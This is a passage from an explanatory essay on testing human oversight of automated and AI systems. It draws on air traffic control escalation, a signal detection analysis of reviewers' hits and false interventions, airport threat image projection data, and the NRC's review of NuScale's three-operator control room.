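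A fallback can do harm if it confuses people. Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU believed this would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

### Calling early without overloading the supervisor

Calling early leaves the supervisor more time to respond, but many early calls will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose ten controllers each see six alerts an hour and call the supervisor about all of them. If each call takes 50 seconds, the supervisor spends 50 minutes of every hour on these 60 calls. If only one alert in 20 needs the supervisor, 57 of the calls are unnecessary.

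The supervisor would then be busy 83% of the time. In earlier studies, operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Calls would also have to queue. In the earlier example, a controller who called immediately had five seconds to spare, so a wait of more than five seconds would make the answer too late. A surge of alerts across many sectors would make the wait longer.

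If controllers call only when a set condition holds, such as a missing warning system or a second open workstation, the number of calls might drop to 12 an hour, which would take ten minutes of the supervisor's time. But some serious problems will meet none of the conditions, so controllers should also be free to call whenever they are worried.

Supervisors can prepare without taking a call for every alert. A controller could mark a sector as difficult on the supervisor's display without needing a reply. If the situation worsens, the supervisor already knows some of the background. Mission control similarly gave on-call staff a 15-minute update every day so that they could take over quickly if necessary.

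Another option is to keep a second qualified person at the workstation, which removes the delay of fetching one. Zurich used to schedule three controllers at night so that two could work while one rested, but cut the number to two because of staff shortages. A permanent second controller adds a salary every night and may have little to do on most nights. The expense is easiest to justify where there would be too little time to call for help.

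If supervisors respond to an unnecessary call for help with irritation, operators will probably wait longer to call the next time. Managers should therefore expect some unnecessary calls and review them without blame. If every call was necessary, operators may be waiting until they are certain they need help, which can be too late in fast work.

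## Testing whether an oversight arrangement works

Controllers can have clear rules for calling for help and still miss conflicts, so managers need to test whether the arrangement works. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, but this is hard to measure directly when serious failures are rare. An air traffic control centre that averages one serious incident every ten years has a 61% chance of going five years without one. If its oversight deteriorated and incidents became twice as frequent, it would still have a 37% chance of going five years without one.

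Most errors never lead to an accident, so an accident-free record is weak evidence of good oversight. Testers can learn more, and sooner, from how overseers handle individual errors.

### Hits, misses and false interventions

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. An overseer's check of an output can end in four ways:

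| | The overseer steps in | The overseer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is sound | False intervention | Correct acceptance |

Test results depend on the overseer's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from sound ones. The threshold is how much evidence of a fault the overseer needs before stepping in. An overseer with a low threshold may catch as many errors as one with high sensitivity, but will also overturn many sound outputs.

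Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer fixes 8 of the wrong ones but also overturns 50 of the 990 correct ones. If each of those 50 becomes wrong, the total number of errors rises from 10 to 52, including the 2 the reviewer missed. The reviewer caught 80% of the original errors and left 95% of the correct decisions alone, but only 8 of the 58 interventions were right.

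Whether the reviewer does more harm than good depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The 8 hits outweigh the 50 false interventions only if missing an error is more than 6.25 times as harmful as overturning a sound decision (50 / 8). Missing an error may well be that much worse in air traffic control, because a controller who rejects a sound route usually replaces it with another safe one and delays the flight by a few minutes. In a court or a benefits office, overturning a sound decision may be as harmful as missing a wrong one.

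*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, gives the formulas:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-intervention rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-intervention rate)]

z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.48 and a threshold of 0.40, where a threshold of 0 would favour neither stepping in nor holding back.

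The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what mistakes cost. The overseer should step in when the evidence is at least this many times more likely to appear with a wrong output than with a sound one:

(sound outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of a false intervention / cost of a miss)

In the example, there are 99 sound outputs for every wrong one. If missing a wrong output and intervening on a sound one are equally harmful, the reviewer should intervene only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with a wrong output as with a sound one. The reviewer instead intervenes at 2.7 times, which would be right only if a miss were about 37 times as harmful as a false intervention.

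The next table shows what the same reviewer could achieve with other thresholds. The figures are rounded to whole decisions and based on the assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The last column counts a miss as 10 units of harm and a false intervention as 1.

| Threshold | Errors caught, out of 10 | Sound decisions overturned, out of 990 | Wrong decisions left | Harm |
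|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| The reviewer's own | 8 | 50 | 52 | 70 |
| Best if a miss is 10 times as costly | 6 | 15 | 19 | 55 |
| Best if both mistakes cost the same | 3 | 1 | 8 | 71 |

The reviewer could reduce harm by stepping in less often, without becoming more skilled. Low sensitivity needs a different remedy, such as better information or training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models that check other models' work, points out that accuracy alone cannot separate these cases. A checker's accuracy may change because it distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or because it flags work as bad more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that measure only people's accuracy and how often they agree with an AI system.

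Applying the theory requires a reasonable number of errors. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10 errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between 44% and 97%.

### Why an override rate is not enough

Many organisations log how often people override a system because the number is easy to collect, but the same override rate can occur whether reviewers reduce or increase errors. Suppose two offices each override 58 of 1,000 outputs. In the first, the reviewer from the example raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 52. In the second, the system makes 60 errors, and staff correct 55 of them but overturn 3 correct outputs, so the number of wrong decisions falls to 8.

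A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because engineers may have improved the software or overseers may have grown careless.

To interpret the rate, someone has to determine which outputs were wrong, including those people accepted. Engineers could check the reviewer's 58 interventions in a day or two, but the two misses are among the 942 accepted decisions. A random sample of 100 of these has an 80% chance of containing neither.

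### What can be found on paper

Documenting an oversight arrangement can reveal some weaknesses before anyone runs a test. The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues has entries for the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and for the people, technology and rules that oversee them. For each layer of oversight, it also covers how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Experts noticed the diffuse responsibility in the hiring case by filling in the template.

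The completed hiring template describes a tool that warns the hiring manager of poor audio, but not how that tool might fail, although the template has a place for this. A tester could switch the tool off and see whether the manager notices. Gaube and colleagues do not expect people to fill in every point, so an omission is a reason to ask a question, not proof that something is wrong.

A document records how people believe the work is done and may leave out steps that matter, such as the Sepsis Watch nurses' chart reviews. Langer, Lazar and Baum argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that this leaves regulators with a dilemma, because checklists are simple but may not work, while testing people in each setting takes a lot of resources. The template is probably most useful for choosing what to test. If it states that a controller can disable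 a faulty tool, a tester can ask a controller to do so in a simulator and time how long it takes.

### Planting faults

When real errors are rare, testers can plant some and record who finds them. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the software reveals whether the item was fake, and if it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets through a bag with a fake item, the software records a miss.

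Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one screener's performance reliably. Reliability is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

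Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect a person's job. By the formula they used, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 3,450 bags to see 100 images and 13,300 to see 390. If faults were planted in recommended routes at the same rate, an air traffic controller who received ten routes an hour would need 345 hours to see 100 faults. A control centre would therefore do better to pool the whole team's results than to rank its controllers.

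The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners' scores on false images predicted how well they did in almost 1,200 of these covert tests, which is good evidence that planted faults measure how well people detect real ones. Earlier evidence was mixed. A study cited by Buser and colleagues found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

This airport's software recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100% while stopping the queue. Testers of an oversight arrangement should therefore also include outputs they know to be sound, and count how many of them the reviewers overturn.

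An air traffic control centre should plant faults such as false routes only in a simulator or in recorded traffic. In live traffic, a false route that a controller accepts could reach a pilot, and even one the controller rejects takes attention away from real aircraft. Missing a planted image of a bomb, by contrast, harms nobody. Faults can also be planted in live work that can wait, such as marking exams, if the software removes them before they take effect.

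Testers can use a planted fault to test a whole team if they track the response beyond the first person who encounters it. For example, they could give the route-finding tool an outdated wind estimate in two simulated sectors, then record whether each controller rejects the bad route, whether the supervisor connects the two cases, and whether the engineers receive enough detail to find the cause. They can also use these records to give team members individual feedback, which reduced social loafing in the experiments on shared monitoring.

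### When people expect planted faults

Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well people usually perform, because people look harder when they expect such faults. People are also more likely to overlook rare targets than common ones, and planting faults makes faults less rare. The screeners in the airport study also knew that the software was monitoring them.

The covert tests answer part of the objection, because they show that scores on planted images help predict who will find a real weapon. But the software planted images throughout the four years, so the study cannot show how well the same people would have done at an airport that planted none.

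The objection is strongest against an organisation that plants faults for one week a year, because the results apply only to that week. If planting never stops, the extra alertness becomes part of the arrangement, and the test measures how people work every day. Airports use false images partly to keep screeners alert. An organisation could plant faults continuously at a low rate and occasionally run covert tests of another kind, to check that people have not just become good at spotting planted faults. This is a real possibility, because screeners at one airport thought about a third of the false images looked unrealistic. The airport in the study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

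Expecting planted faults may also make people more suspicious, so they catch more faults but intervene more often when nothing is wrong. More dangerously, someone could dismiss a real fault as another test. Staff should have to treat every fault as real until the system reveals that it was planted.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

People in a simulator always expect trouble, so a simulator probably shows a crew near its best. Simulator tests can still show that an arrangement does not work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a guide, NUREG-0711, for reviewing how well a nuclear plant's design suits the people who run it. In the validation stage, crews operate a simulator of the complete control room. The simulator should closely reproduce the real room's alarms, displays, procedures, communications and layout. The participants should vary in age and skill, and testers should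 not select them for good performance.

The company NuScale wanted to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. Existing rules would have required an operator at the controls of each, but NuScale proposed a crew of six. In August 2016, two crews each completed three scenarios, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of tests, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* describes how its staff reviewed the exercise. NuScale chose conditions likely to cause a high workload, such as problems in several reactors at once, and kept the scenarios secret from the crews. It measured three things:

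- **Task performance:** whether the crew completed each task, within a time limit where there was one.
- **Workload:** how demanding the operators rated the work on a standard NASA questionnaire.
- **Situation awareness:** how well they answered questions about the state of the plant.

NuScale set the pass marks beforehand. If a crew had failed, NuScale would have had to correct the problem and test again, but both crews passed. NuScale then tested crews of three and published the NRC's evaluation of that test (NuScale, 2021). Again, two crews each faced three new scenarios. In one, a reactor core was damaged whatever the crew did. Another combined a severe event in one reactor with further problems in a second. In the third, an event affected all the reactors, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

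The crews completed every task except an administrative one that had no time limit, which a more urgent problem had interrupted. Average workload was between 10 and 28 out of 100, depending on the operator's role. The highest single rating was 80, for one supervisor's frustration in the scenario with the damaged core. Situation awareness averaged 97%. The NRC accepted the crew of three, and its independent advisory committee, the ACRS, agreed in *NuScale Topical Report* (2021).

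Six successful runs are weak evidence about rare failures. Crews that failed one such scenario in ten would still pass six in a row more than half the time. The case for three operators rests at least as much on the design of the reactors, which need no human action for 72 hours in any of the accidents they are designed to withstand. In the more extreme accidents that NuScale analysed, only two human actions matter, and one person can take either from the control room. The NRC made its approval conditional on these features, so the result does not apply to a control room where people have to act within seconds.

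A test can also miss a function that nobody measures. American reactor crews have included a technical adviser since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but NuScale's crew of three has no separate one. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, Bley agreed with his fellow committee members that this was acceptable for NuScale. However, he argued that the NRC's staff had addressed workload and education but not the adviser's value as an independent observer.

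Bley cites an experiment in which the Halden Project, a nuclear research programme, placed the adviser at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk or in a separate room. Crews showed groupthink, in which a group ignores information that contradicts its shared view, unless the adviser sat in the separate room. Crews preferred to have the adviser beside them, where the supervisor often used the adviser as an extra operator. NRC staff gave the groupthink finding little weight because it had done no harm, but Bley attributed the lack of harm to luck. His point is fair, because good scores for workload and awareness cannot show whether anyone would challenge a crew that had misunderstood the situation.

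The advisory committee recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the crew while the first plant starts up. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer interface and wanted drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly.

### Raising the difficulty until performance falls

Before the second test, the crews of three also ran the 2016 scenarios as a check on their readiness. Their situation awareness averaged 93%, the same as for the crews of six, and their workload was similar. This is encouraging, but the scenarios may have been too easy to show what the other three operators contribute.

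Joint activity testing is a way to find out where an arrangement begins to fail. Testers treat the people and the automated system as one unit and make the work harder in steps. They vary the difficulty of the task separately from the quality of the machine's advice, because a team may cope with heavy traffic or with bad advice but not with both. For a tool that recommends routes, the results might look like this (all figures are invented):

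| Traffic | Conflicts solved in time without the tool | With the tool, when its advice is right | With the tool, when its advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Normal | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Heavy | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Very heavy | 78% | 94% | 35% |

In a test under normal traffic, the tool would appear to make little difference. In heavy traffic, correct advice helps controllers, but those who receive wrong advice do much worse than those without the tool, probably because they no longer have time to check it. Averaging all twelve results would hide this. Testers should also record whether the team noticed it was struggling, called for help and recovered afterwards.

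Crews improve with practice, so testers need to vary the order of the runs. Testing all twelve combinations takes many runs, so a centre with few controllers could start with heavy traffic and wrong advice, where the risk is greatest. If its results resembled those in the table, it could have supervisors split a sector before traffic becomes heavy, or switch the tool off as soon as the tool's wind data are out of date.
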